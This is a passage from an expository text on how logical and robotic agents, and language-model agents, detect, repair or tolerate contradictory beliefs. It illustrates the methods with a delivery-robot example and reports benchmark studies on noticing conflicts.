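### Repairing a planning problem that is already contradictory

Both operations have trouble if the old beliefs already contradict one another. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, give the example of a planning agent that has to explain its plan to a person who understands the problem differently. The agent has one knowledge base for its own beliefs and another for the person's.

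In the example, action A requires condition P and achieves the goal G. Action B requires condition E and also achieves G. At the start, P is true and both E and G are false, so the plan is simply to perform A. The person does not know that A achieves G. Their knowledge base also states that the goal is reached after one step, because in this encoding a plan is a model of the knowledge base. It is contradictory:

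1. G is false at the start and true after one step.
2. As far as the person knows, only B can make G true. So someone performs B.
3. B requires E, so E is true at the start.
4. But E is false at the start.

Because of the contradiction, the person cannot see any way to reach the goal G in one step. The agent wants to add the rules that action A achieves G and that, if G becomes true, someone performed A or B. Adding them does not help, because the person's old rule still implies that someone performed B.

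Update cannot be applied to a contradictory knowledge base, because it changes each world that the agent considers possible, and such a knowledge base has no possible worlds. AGM revision can be applied, and it returns a consistent result, because its consistency postulate puts no condition on the old beliefs. But the old belief set contains every sentence, so the result cannot reflect the person's particular beliefs. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that revision cannot be applied to a contradictory knowledge base, which is too strong for AGM revision.

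Revising the person's original list would preserve more. Five of its sentences conflict when taken together: G is false at the start, G is true after one step, E is false at the start, B requires E, and only B can make G true. Removing any one of them would end the conflict, and logic alone gives no reason to choose one over another, even though removing the second would abandon the goal.

Vasileiou and colleagues use the agent's knowledge base to decide which of the person's sentences to withdraw. The agent's knowledge base and the plan together have exactly one model, in which A occurs, B does not, and G changes from false to true. The program checks each of the person's sentences against that model. The only false sentence is the rule that only B can make G true, so the program replaces it with the agent's rule that only A or B can. After the program also adds the rule that A makes G true,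 the person's knowledge base is consistent and supports the plan.

This repair is better than deletion because it corrects the faulty rule instead of losing it, but it requires a second, trusted knowledge base. The delivery robot has none, and if the agent's own knowledge base were wrong, the repair would overwrite the person's true beliefs with false ones.

### Refusing an action or repairing its result

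A system that acts can also try to prevent contradictions. A *knowledge and action base* consists of general rules that never change, a list of facts, and actions that add and delete facts. In the basic version, the system blocks any action whose result would contradict the rules.

Refusing an action that would cause a contradiction works well when the contradiction shows that the action is a mistake, such as assigning two parcels to a locker that holds only one. Calvanese, Kharlamov and colleagues (2013) object in *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases* that refusing the whole action is too drastic, because the conflict may concern only a small part of the facts. Refusing is even worse when the new fact describes something that has already happened. For example, if a robot rejects the 6:00 message about the night lock, the door is still locked.

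Calvanese and colleagues therefore let the system carry out the action and then repair the facts in one of two ways. A *bold repair* keeps one maximal consistent subset of the facts, of which there may be exponentially many. A *certain repair* keeps only the facts that all of those subsets share. A later paper, *Verification of Generalized Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases* (Calvanese, Montali and Santoso, 2015), includes a third method, which gives new facts priority over old ones.

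For the delivery robot, the rules about the door would be fixed and only its four readings could go. If the message about the night lock arrives last, the methods give these results:

| Method | Readings the robot keeps | What it concludes about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the message | reader, camera, battery | open |
| Bold repair, one option | reader, camera, battery | open |
| Bold repair, the other option | night lock, battery | shut |
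| Certain repair | battery | nothing |
| New facts have priority | night lock, battery | shut |

At 6:00, priority for new facts gives the right answer because the older readings are out of date. It would give the wrong answer if the message about the lock were false. The certain repair never requires the robot to choose which of the conflicting beliefs to keep, but it discards at least one true reading in both cases. That loss may be acceptable for a robot that can ask for help.

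When several repairs are possible, a designer may want to know in advance whether a system can still reach its goal. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish "optimistic" reachability, where some sequence of actions and repairs leads to the goal, from "robust" reachability, where the system can reach the goal whichever repairs it makes. A university, for example, could check that every student in its records can still graduate whichever facts the repairs remove. No program can answer even simple reachability questions for every such system. Calvanese and colleagues prove that a program can answer them if there is a limit on how many different objects appear in any one run, even when the system makes repairs.

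These checks apply to the contents of the knowledge base. If the robot repairs its beliefs by dropping the report about the night lock, delivery becomes reachable in the optimistic sense, even if the door is actually locked.

### Explaining a surprise by what happened

A robot can also look for events that would explain the conflict. Gspandl, Pill and colleagues took this approach in *Belief Management for High-Level Robot Programs* (2011) with IndiGolog, a logic-based language for controlling robots. IndiGolog normally assumes that actions turn out as described and that the robot learns of every outside event.

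In their example, a robot picks up a letter, goes to room 1 and drops the letter there. It then checks, and its sensor reports something other than what it expected. At least three histories could explain this:

- The robot failed to pick up the letter, so it had nothing to drop.
- The sensor reading is wrong.
- Somebody snatched the letter on the way.

The system builds such histories by changing the outcomes of recorded actions or inserting unseen events. Each change carries a penalty, and the system prefers the history with the lowest total. It then sets its facts to match that history, so the robot can carry on from a consistent knowledge base. It also keeps a limited number of other histories in case later readings rule out its first choice. *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration* (Johnson, 2006) develops a related idea for belief bases, in which a program reconsiders its earlier removals.

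This still favors small changes, but it counts events instead of sentences, which can alter the result. The delivery robot's two outdated readings count as one change because a single unseen event at 6:00 explains both. A faulty lock sensor also counts as one change, so the robot chooses between the two explanations using the penalties the designer assigned.

The number of possible histories grows very fast with the number of actions. Suppose a robot has performed 40 actions, each action could have gone wrong in one way, and up to two unseen events of a single kind could have followed each action. Gspandl and colleagues' formula gives 6⁴⁰ candidate histories, or about 10³¹. If no more than two things went wrong in total, only 3,280 remain, so it helps to consider the simplest explanations first.

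The robot could also gather evidence before settling on one history. *Belief Repair for Intelligent Autonomous Robots*, an Austrian research project that ran from 2010 to 2014, aimed to have robots generate plans to confirm or delete doubtful facts. Its description compares this to a person unsure which floor they are on going back to the lift to check.

Gspandl and colleagues tested their system on simulated delivery robots in an office with 59 rooms and 12 stretches of hallway. Each robot had to move three objects, which typically took 40 actions if nothing went wrong. One version used the new system and the other did not. The researchers made the task harder in four stages:

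1. The robot picked up the wrong object with probability 0.2 and failed to pick up anything with probability 0.4.
2. It also failed to release an object with probability 0.3.
3. Its sensing also failed with probability 0.05.
4. Other agents also snatched objects from it with probability 0.2.

The robots received sensor data after every action, every second action or every third action. For each combination, both versions attempted 50 missions ten times each. A mission failed if the program aborted, if it took more than 120 minutes, or if the objects ended up in the wrong places. The table gives the percentage of successful missions, first without the system and then with it:

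| Sensor data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action | 100 → 100 | 51 → 100 | 18 → 96 | 6 → 77 |
| After every second action | 38 → 100 | 24 → 100 | 15 → 80 | 4 → 65 |
| After every third action | 31 → 99 | 20 → 99 | 17 → 71 | 3 → 52 |

The plain robot performed perfectly only when its sensors were reliable, it checked after every action, and the only faults were in picking things up. With less frequent data it usually failed, while the robot that explained unexpected observations still completed almost every mission in the first two stages. False sensor readings made both robots perform worse, probably because a robot that trusts a false reading may invent an event to explain it.

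The robot without the extra reasoning needed about 29 seconds on average in every setting. The robot with it needed 38 to 87 seconds in the first three stages, but 644 to 845 seconds in the fourth, when other agents could snatch objects, because an unseen theft might have happened at many points in the history.

The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the test favoured the system because the designers had described every kind of simulated fault to the robot in advance. Gspandl and colleagues acknowledge that all possible faults have to be modelled and leave open how a robot could cope with one that nobody had foreseen. They also compared their system only with a robot that didn't try to explain surprises, so the results don't show how much of the gain would have come from a simpler remedy, such as looking again before acting.

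## Reasoning with a contradiction left in place

A robot that withdraws a belief before anyone has checked the door may withdraw a true one. If the caretaker is busy for an hour, the robot could instead keep all eight beliefs and go on reporting its battery level and planning other trips, provided the conflict about the door doesn't affect its other conclusions. Classical logic can't prevent this. Paraconsistent logics can, because they reject explosion, but most also give up some inference that people use every day.

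### Belnap's four values

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap asked how a computer should answer questions when its information comes from several sources that may disagree. For each basic statement, Belnap's computer records one of four values:

| | No source denies it | Some source denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Some source asserts it | true | both |
| No source asserts it | neither | false |

The values describe the computer's information, so "both" doesn't mean that a door can really be open and shut at once.

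*Logic for Equivocators*, by the philosopher David Lewis, gives the usual rules for compound sentences. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false. The only difference from ordinary logic is that a sentence can be both true and false, or neither. An inference is valid if its conclusion is at least true (that is, "true" or "both") whenever all its premises are.

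Suppose "the door is open" has the value "both" and "the battery is flat" is simply false. The four-line proof that the battery is flat then goes wrong at the end:

1. "The door is open" is at least true.
2. "The door is open or the battery is flat" is at least true, because its first part is.
3. "The door is not open" is at least true, because "the door is open" is also false.
4. "The battery is flat" is false.

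Lines 1 to 3 are acceptable, but line 4 does not follow from lines 2 and 3. Elimination works only if a sentence can't be true when its denial is true, and a sentence with the value "both" is true and false at the same time.

This remedy makes every rule on the robot's list useless, including rules that have nothing to do with the conflict. Classically, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so getting B from A and the conditional is also a case of elimination. The robot therefore can't conclude from beliefs 1 and 2 that the door is open, because if "the reader is green" were "both", belief 1 would be true even with the door shut. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem provers, notes that the logic has no conditional of its own and calls it "Not very useful!"

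A designer can add a separate conditional that does let the robot infer B from A and "if A then B". The robot then derives both that the door is open and that it is not, and gives "the door is open" the value "both". The robot still can't reason by elimination.

Four values are also too few when computers report to one another. Suppose a server receives a report from one robot that a sentence is true and a report from another that it is "both". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, the server would lose information if it reduced this pair of reports to "both". It needs 16 values, one for every combination of the four possible reports.

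### Getting ordinary inferences back

Suppose the robot also believes that it can reach the depot if the battery is charged. Belnap's logic doesn't let the robot conclude that it can reach the depot, because "the battery is charged" might have the value "both". But the robot has no evidence of a conflict about the battery.

Adaptive logics make use of this. The logician Diderik Batens describes them as interpreting a set of premises "as consistently as possible". An adaptive logic starts from a weak paraconsistent logic and adds classical steps wherever they do no harm. If the weak logic is Belnap's, a proof could run like this:

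1. The robot derives that it can reach the depot. Beside this line it notes an assumption, that "the battery is charged" is not "both".
2. It derives that the door is open, assuming that "the reader is green" is not "both".
3. It derives that the door is not open, assuming that "the night lock is on" is not "both".
4. Using only the weak logic, it proves that at least one of three sentences is "both": "the reader is green", "the night lock is on" or "the door is open".
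5. It withdraws lines 2 and 3, because each depends on a suspect sentence. Line 1 stays.

The robot can use elimination and its other rules except when reasoning about the door. But a line may look safe until a later step casts doubt on its assumption. Horsten and Welch (2007) proved that no program can determine in general which conclusions will survive for good, even when the premises are propositional and a program can recognise each of them. A program can determine this for a finite propositional list like the robot's, but not always for a finite list of first-order sentences.

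### What the consistent parts of the list support

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to keep classical logic but apply it only to maximal consistent subsets of the beliefs. The robot's beliefs have six such subsets, one for each minimal repair. All six contain beliefs 7 and 8. Two entail that the door is open, and four entail that it is shut.

A cautious robot accepts only what follows from all six, so it accepts that the battery is charged and draws no conclusion about the door. A bold robot accepts whatever follows from at least one, so it believes both that the door is open and that it is shut. It must not reason from these two beliefs together, because it could then prove again that the battery is flat.

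Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses five versions of the idea. The table applies them to the robot.

| Version | The robot accepts what follows from | The door is | Driving through it delivers the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | the beliefs that all six subsets share | no opinion | no opinion |
| Strong | every subset | no opinion | no opinion |
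| C-based | every one of the largest subsets | open | yes |
| Weak | at least one subset | open and shut | yes |
| Argued | at least one subset, if none entails the opposite | no opinion | yes |

The free, strong and C-based versions always give consistent conclusions. The C-based version favours the two subsets that leave out a single belief, so it shares the weakness of counting sentences. The result in the last row is odd, because the robot draws no conclusion about whether the door is open, yet it concludes that driving through it will work. It can derive that conclusion from the subsets in which the door is open, and no subset entails the opposite, because the robot has no belief about what happens when it drives at a shut door. A planner that used the argued version would need beliefs about how its actions fail as well as how they succeed.

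These methods also depend on how the sentences are divided. Suppose one device sends a single message, "the night lock is on and the battery is charged". One of the maximal consistent subsets leaves out the whole message, so the cautious robot no longer accepts that the battery is charged. A robot using Belnap's values can still split the message, because a sentence with "and" entails each of its parts, and the conflict affects only the part about the lock. The two approaches are still related. In *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms*, Batens showed that all these versions are adaptive logics if the premises are interpreted in a particular way.

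### Adding a ranking without deleting anything

*A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), a reworking of a 1992 paper, uses reliability to choose among the consistent subsets. Given a complete reliability ranking, the robot works down it as the second robot did in the comparison of repairs, but it only sets beliefs aside, so it can bring them back.

Suppose a camera reports that the door is open. A more reliable logbook lists the door as shut and the corridor lights as off, and an even more reliable sensor reports that the lights are on.

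1. The robot notices that the camera conflicts with the logbook, and sets aside the camera's report.
2. It then notices that the logbook conflicts with the light sensor, and sets aside the logbook entry.
3. Nothing now contradicts the camera, so the robot accepts its report again.

Roos gets this effect by recording which premises support a conclusion and which premise must be rejected if certain others are true. Both kinds of argument stay valid whatever the robot currently believes, so it can reconsider which premises to accept whenever it finds a new conflict.

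The ranking can be partial. Roos considers every complete ranking that agrees with the designer's comparisons, and accepts only conclusions that follow under all of them. For example, a designer may be sure only that the reader and camera readings (beliefs 2 and 6) are less reliable than belief 3 and less reliable than belief 4. Under every complete ranking that agrees with this, the robot keeps beliefs 3 and 4, sets aside one of beliefs 1 and 2 and one of beliefs 5 and 6, and concludes that the door is shut. The designer doesn't have to say whether the badge rule is more reliable than the badge reader.

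### Keeping conflicting beliefs in separate contexts

Lewis doubted that people handle contradictions with anything like Belnap's logic, and gave an example from his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these but never all three together, because different situations called up different fragments of his beliefs, and each fragment was consistent. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his beliefs and now thought that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

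On this account, someone believes a sentence if it is true according to at least one fragment. Classical logic applies in full within each fragment, but a person may believe A and believe B without believing "A and B" when no fragment contains both. Lewis objects to using Belnap's values for beliefs because their rule for "and" makes "A and B" true whenever A and B are, and that rule fails for fragmented beliefs.

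A program can do something similar with explicit labels. McCarthy proposed writing ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c", where a context might be a newspaper article or somebody's beliefs. *Qiana* (Coumes, Paris and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works with ordinary first-order theorem provers and allows a context to contain contradictions. The robot could store "according to the reader and camera, the door is open" and "according to the night lock, the door is shut" without contradiction. The contradiction returns if the designer adds a rule that whatever is true in either context is true of the world, but the robot needs some rule of that kind to act on its sensors.

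Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that people sometimes need two conflicting fragments at once. One example is a smoker who has decided for the fourth time to quit. The smoker's history supports "I will smoke again", while the decision to quit supports "I won't". A smoker who relies only on the history may lose the sense of being in control, while relying only on the decision may lead to overconfidence and a failure to take precautions. The robot's position is simpler, but it too has to bring its two contexts together at some point to notice that they conflict.

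### Reasoning one step at a time

The methods so far describe which conclusions an agent may accept, and give little attention to when it reaches them. Active logic, which Donald Perlis, Michael Anderson and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland, makes time part of the reasoning. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, start from the observation that an agent has only ever worked out some of the consequences of its beliefs. At each step, the agent builds its next list of beliefs from the present one. The main rules are roughly these:

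- If the list says that the time is t, the next list says that it is t + 1.
- The agent keeps a belief for the next step unless the list also contains its denial.
- From A and "if A then B", the agent adds B, unless the list contains the denial of either premise.
- If the list contains both A and "not A" at time t, the agent adds Contra(A, t), which records that it contradicted itself about A at that time.

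The robot's reasoning then begins as follows:

| Time | What the robot adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | the eight beliefs |
| 1 | "the door is open" (from 1 and 2, and from 5 and 6); "the door is not open" (from 3 and 4) |
| 2 | Contra("the door is open", 1) |

The robot never uses belief 7, because by the time it could, the list already contains "the door is not open". It doesn't conclude that driving delivers the parcel, and it still believes that the battery is charged. Beliefs 1 to 6 remain available, so under these simple rules the robot derives the same two sentences at every step and records a new conflict each time, until it deals with the beliefs that produce them.

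The Contra sentence makes this possible, because the robot can reason about it like any other belief. The robot might look for the source of the conflict, avoid using either sentence for now, or later reinstate one of them. In a truth maintenance system, a separate module would handle the conflict.

The robot can still keep a bad conclusion if it draws it before recording the conflict. Suppose that instead of belief 3 the robot has two rules: if the night lock is on, the bolt is out, and if the bolt is out, the door is not open. At time 1 it derives that the door is open and that the bolt is out, but not yet that the door is not open. At time 2 it derives both that driving delivers the parcel and that the door is not open. It records the conflict at time 3 but keeps its belief about the parcel, because nothing on the list contradicts it. A designer would need to add a rule for re-examining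 whatever the robot derived from the sentences now in conflict.

It is also easy to let explosion back in. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, represent an unnoticed contradiction by treating different occurrences of a sentence as if they were different sentences. An agent that hasn't yet connected its beliefs about the door might in effect believe "door₁ is open" and "door₂ is not open", which are consistent. In an earlier version of the theory, the labels disappeared after every step. Johan Hovold showed that this version was explosive. Suppose the robot believes that the reader is green, that a green reader means an open door, and that the door is not open:

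1. From "the door is not open", it derives "if the door is open, the battery is flat".
2. The labels disappear, and it applies new ones that separate "the door is not open" from its other beliefs.
3. From the green reader and the two conditionals, it derives in a single step that the battery is flat.

Turing had shown Wittgenstein much the same route. Anderson and colleagues responded by making the labels permanent in the theory. A practical agent can instead drop the rule used in step 1. Anderson and colleagues do not settle which sets of rules give such an agent the most useful conclusions without allowing explosion.

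### A small core for handling errors

Recording a conflict helps only if the agent has something sensible to do next. In *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense*, Perlis imagines a player at an outdoor draughts tournament whose pieces roll into a storm drain. A sensible player soon gives up and asks the referees, rather than spending the afternoon working out how to retrieve the pieces, although this has little to do with draughts. Perlis suggests that a few such strategies cover a wide range of surprises: ask for help, try again, make a small random change, give up, or, when there is time, practise the missing skill.

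Perlis hypothesizes that a program could hold these strategies in a small "core" whose size hardly depends on how much the agent knows. Keeping the core separate from the knowledge base would prevent contradictions in the knowledge base from affecting it. If the robot's planner starts proving absurd things about the battery, the core can detect this and redirect the planner. A designer could also check the core for consistency, because it would contain only a handful of strategies such as "ask for help".

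Perlis also gives four reasons for merging the two. An agent may learn to treat a former surprise as ordinary knowledge. It may have to explain its behaviour, for example by saying that it got confused and started over. It may want to examine and improve its own strategies. And the core may itself go wrong, and a separate core would then need another one to watch over it. But merging them exposes the core to the contradictions it is supposed to handle, and Perlis doesn't settle which design is better. Separation looks better for the delivery robot, which needs to stop and ask for help far more than it needs to explain itself.

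The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Perlis cites working systems in several domains that have a separate core, along with psychological studies of how people monitor their own progress. As Perlis says, there isn't enough data to settle whether a core would work as well with a very large knowledge base, so this remains a matter of opinion.

### The preface paradox

So far the robot has tolerated a contradiction only until it could resolve it, but keeping one may sometimes be reasonable. In the preface paradox mentioned earlier, an author can reasonably believe every claim in a book and also believe that the book contains an error. The paradox goes back to 1964, when David Makinson, a graduate student who later co-founded the AGM theory of belief revision, was reading a textbook whose author acknowledged in the preface that errors must remain.

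If a book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The author should therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains an error. This belief and the 300 claims can't all be true, although each is very probably true.

Henry Kyburg had found a similar puzzle in a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. Kyburg concluded that a person may accept A and accept B without being entitled to accept "A and B". Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, takes a milder view, because the damage from combining beliefs has a limit:

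P(A and B is false) ≤ P(A is false) + P(B is false).

Combining five claims from the book gives a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.95. With a hundred claims, the formula guarantees nothing. Makinson therefore calls the rule "lossy", like a method of image compression, and recommends using it sparingly and starting from beliefs well above the confidence one needs.

Makinson suggests two tests for whether to keep a known contradiction: the smallest contradictory subset of the beliefs should be large, and removing the contradiction should have serious drawbacks. There is no exact threshold for "large". The book passes both tests. Dropping any one claim, or the admission in the preface, makes the rest consistent, so the smallest contradictory subset is the entire set. Dropping the admission would be overconfident, and cutting enough claims to be sure of the rest would leave a very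 thin book. Makinson thinks the author should recheck everything, but only for as long as the effort is bearable.

The delivery robot's contradiction fails the first test, since each of its two minimal inconsistent subsets contains only four beliefs. It probably also fails the second, because a caretaker could resolve most of it by looking once at the door. A contradiction in a warehouse robot's beliefs might pass both. Suppose the robot has 10,000 shelf records, each correct with probability 0.999, and also believes that at least one is wrong. The robot should keep using the records but expect about ten to be wrong.

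Maximal consistent subsets work badly here. One subset contains all 10,000 records and leaves out the belief about errors. Each of the others keeps that belief and leaves out one record, so it entails that this record is wrong. A cautious robot that accepts only what follows from every subset would accept none of the 10,000 records. It would also conclude that at most one record is wrong, which is almost certainly false. Active logic would cause less trouble because its simple rules would never combine all the records and so never reach a direct conflict. When a contradiction comes from accumulated uncertainty, the agent needs to limit how many beliefs it combines. To handle the conflict about the door, the robot needs to quarantine a few suspect beliefs instead.

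### Whether tolerated errors get fixed

An agent that can tolerate a contradiction has less reason to remove it. Makinson considers the worry that tolerance would license "logical irresponsibility". The two tests address this worry, because under them an agent that could easily remove a small contradiction has no excuse for keeping it. Johnston likewise thinks that some contradictions aren't worth resolving, such as conflicting beliefs about welding that someone picked up in a lecture and will never use, while others need to be resolved by a deadline.

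These principles are for an agent that knows about the contradiction. Gutsche points out in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, that a contradiction nobody has noticed triggers no revision. In Gutsche's example, someone pays €10 a month for a 50 per cent discount, spends €100 a year at the reduced prices, and believes that the subscription saves money. The subscription costs €120 a year and saves €100, but the person hasn't worked this out.

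Gutsche also cites experiments suggesting that agents can remove contradictions without detecting them. Agents with different vocabularies corrected their translations whenever communication failed, and they always ended up with consistent beliefs, provided each agent eventually used all its translations. The condition matters because an error can last indefinitely in an unused part of the knowledge base, as SUMO's hidden contradictions did.

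When the agent has found the contradiction, the objection is mostly about design. Neither Belnap's values nor maximal consistent subsets prompt an agent to investigate. Active logic produces a record that could prompt it, but only if the designer supplies rules that act on the record. The delivery robot could turn each recorded conflict into a task with a deadline, such as "find out whether the door is open before driving through it". Conflicts that affect no plan could wait.

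### Whether the robot should drive

Johnston reports the worry that, if the question is whether P, believing both P and not-P is no better than starting from scratch. For example, someone who is told that a door is both open and shut seems to have learned nothing about whether to go through it.

That is a little too strong. "Neither" would mean that the robot has no information about the door, while "both" means that at least one of its sources or rules has failed, which is a reason to check them. But the robot can't base an action on "both", and with the wrong rules that value can be dangerous. If the designer has added the stronger conditional to Belnap's logic, "the door is open" is true enough for belief 7 to apply. The robot then concludes that driving delivers the parcel, despite the evidence that the door is shut.

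One remedy is to accept a plan only if it works according to every maximal consistent subset of the robot's beliefs. Driving through the door fails this test, since four of the six subsets entail that the door is shut. Driving up to the doorway, stopping and calling the caretaker would pass if the robot's beliefs about stopping and calling are not part of the conflict. Planning from Perlis's core would lead to much the same result.

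If nobody answers, the robot needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, which none of these logics supplies. If failures are independent and have the probabilities used earlier, the probability that the door is shut is roughly 0.28. Suppose hitting a shut door is 20 times as bad as waiting. Driving then has an expected loss of 0.28 × 20 = 5.6, against 1 for waiting, so the robot should wait even though the door is probably open. It should drive only if the probability that the door is shut is below 1 in 20.

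## Whether language-model agents notice contradictions

The methods in the previous section work on a list of sentences, which a language-model agent doesn't have. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. An agent built on one plans by writing its next step in response to instructions, documents, its own notes and the results of the tools it uses. These can contradict one another or what the model learned in training, and nothing tests them for consistency unless a designer adds a check.

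*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a simple case. A user asks an agent to forward the confirmation of Alice's 2 pm meeting, but the calendar shows the meeting at 3 pm. The agent should point out the discrepancy and ask what to do, which takes three abilities:

- **Having both statements in view.** The agent has to open the calendar.
- **Noticing the conflict.** It has to compare the two times.
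- **Changing the action.** It has to ask before it forwards anything.

An agent that simply forwards the message may have failed at any of these, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Getting both statements in view

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so designers often divide a large job among several agents. A lead agent assigns documents to workers, which read them and send back summaries. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested how this division affects whether agents catch contradictions. They planted 73 conflicts in 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's documents and reports anything worrying. To create each conflict, they changed a figure, such as a year's revenue, in some documents but not in others. They ran three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) twice on every task under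 each of three arrangements, with the same spending limit. Each arrangement therefore gave 438 chances to catch a conflict (73 conflicts, three models, two runs), and the table gives percentages of that total.

| | One agent works alone | The lead may use workers | The lead must use workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents retrieved both figures | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
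| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

Requiring the agents to delegate led them to find more of the evidence but report fewer of the conflicts. Most of the loss happened when the workers summarized their findings. The workers collectively retrieved 301 pairs of figures, but their summaries included both figures for only 106 of those pairs.

The delivery robot example shows why a careful worker might leave out the crucial figure. Suppose one worker reads the badge reader's log and another reads the night lock's. A green reader and a lock that is on are each unremarkable alone, so neither worker has a reason to mention its reading. Searching SUMO in pieces could likewise miss a contradiction between statements in different pieces.

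When a single worker had read both conflicting figures, the final report flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for an agent working alone on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, the rate was 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the lone agent. Even when both figures reached the lead agent, it flagged 72.2 per cent of the pairs from one worker but only 17.1 per cent of those from different workers. This is probably because a worker that has both figures can compare them and report the discrepancy itself.

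The overall fall in detection is less certain than the loss in the summaries. The number of conflicts flagged fell from 71 to 58, but Claude Haiku 5.5 improved slightly, from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also barred the lead from opening documents when it had to delegate, so the result may not apply to leads that can check documents themselves. When delegation was optional, the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and the leads did nearly all the useful reading.

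An agent's memory can lose track of a contradiction in much the same way. Many agents keep short notes on earlier conversations, which a separate memory system extracts and retrieves. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four such systems long series of conversations containing conflicting information about a user. One system, Letta, preserved the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases, while the other three did so in 69.1, 47.0 and 46.2 per cent. Those three often kept relevant facts but lost the date, source or circumstances that explained the conflict.

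### Noticing a conflict in plain sight

In the document study, the agent working alone retrieved both figures half the time but flagged only about a sixth of the conflicts, so having both figures is not enough for an agent to notice that they conflict. Logic puzzles are a more direct test of noticing, because the whole problem fits in a few lines.

In November 2026 Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen models puzzles of this form, with random strings as names and some irrelevant rules mixed in:

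- If X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅.
- X₀ holds.
- X₂ is false.
- Is X₅ true?

The sixteen models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. All had openly available weights and were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Seven were instruction-tuned models, which answer directly. Six of these never answered "Indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 attempts. The other nine were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. Their scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.725.

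The zeros do not prove that the instruction-tuned models were unable to see the contradiction. In classical logic, the premises entail both that X₅ is true and that it is false. The proof that it is true is not vacuous, because it needs only X₀ and the five rules, which are consistent by themselves. Among the methods based on maximal consistent subsets, the strong version leaves X₅ undecided, while the argued version concludes that it is true.

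Islam and colleagues asked the models to answer based only on the rules, but did not tell them to choose "Indeterminate" when the rules conflict. "True" was also the correct answer in the rest of the test, where all seven instruction-tuned models followed consistent chains of 128 steps without an error. A model that answered "True" to everything would have done just as well there and scored zero on the contradictions. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't show whether a model detected the conflict.

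The reasoning models' "Indeterminate" answers are better evidence, because a model that overlooked the statement about X₂ would have little reason to give them. But these models' scores depended on whether the contradicting statement came before or after the rules. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.55 when the statement came first and 0.90 when it came after the rules. Some of the others did better when it came first.

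In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description of an imaginary map. It stated the position of each place relative to the next, with distances that could not all be right. They asked how two places were related and told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did so in 98.95 per cent of 380 cases, the older o1-mini in 91.32 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 58.42 per cent, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, in 15 per cent.

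GPT-4o's low score may reflect poor arithmetic more than a failure to notice contradictions. On consistent maps described in the same way, it got about 72 per cent of the directions wrong, while o4-mini got at most about 3 per cent wrong. A model that can't add up the distances can't tell that they conflict. The high scores also call for some caution. Every map in this part of the test was contradictory, so a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100 per cent.

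### The same model, asked to solve or to check

The puzzles and the maps differ in too many ways to show how much the wording of the request matters. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) kept the model and the facts the same and changed only the request. They made 108 contradictory versions of 91 descriptions of American taxpayers. In one, Alice was paid $39,212 and files jointly with Bob, but a later sentence has them filing separately.

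The researchers first asked each model for the tax due and allowed it to return nothing if the facts did not determine the amount. Four of the six models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) were accurate on ordinary cases. On contradictory cases, these four declined to answer at most 15 per cent of the time. In 63 to 76 per cent of contradictory cases, they returned roughly the figure that had been correct before the contradiction was added. For example, GPT-5 mini gave Alice's bill as $6,621 with or without the sentence that introduced the contradiction.

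The researchers then asked the same models whether the facts were complete and consistent, without asking for a calculation. The four models now flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the same contradictions.

These models could find most of the conflicts but usually did not report them while working on something else. Some may have noticed a conflict and treated one of the sentences as a mistake, but they could not report this because they could return only a number or nothing. Either way, a program that uses the number gets no warning of the conflict.

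This suggests a safeguard that takes only one extra call to the same model. The designer uses that call to ask only about consistency, and withholds the answer if the model reports a contradiction. With this check, all six models withheld answers in 70 to 83 per cent of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on ordinary cases fell by no more than 5.1 percentage points.

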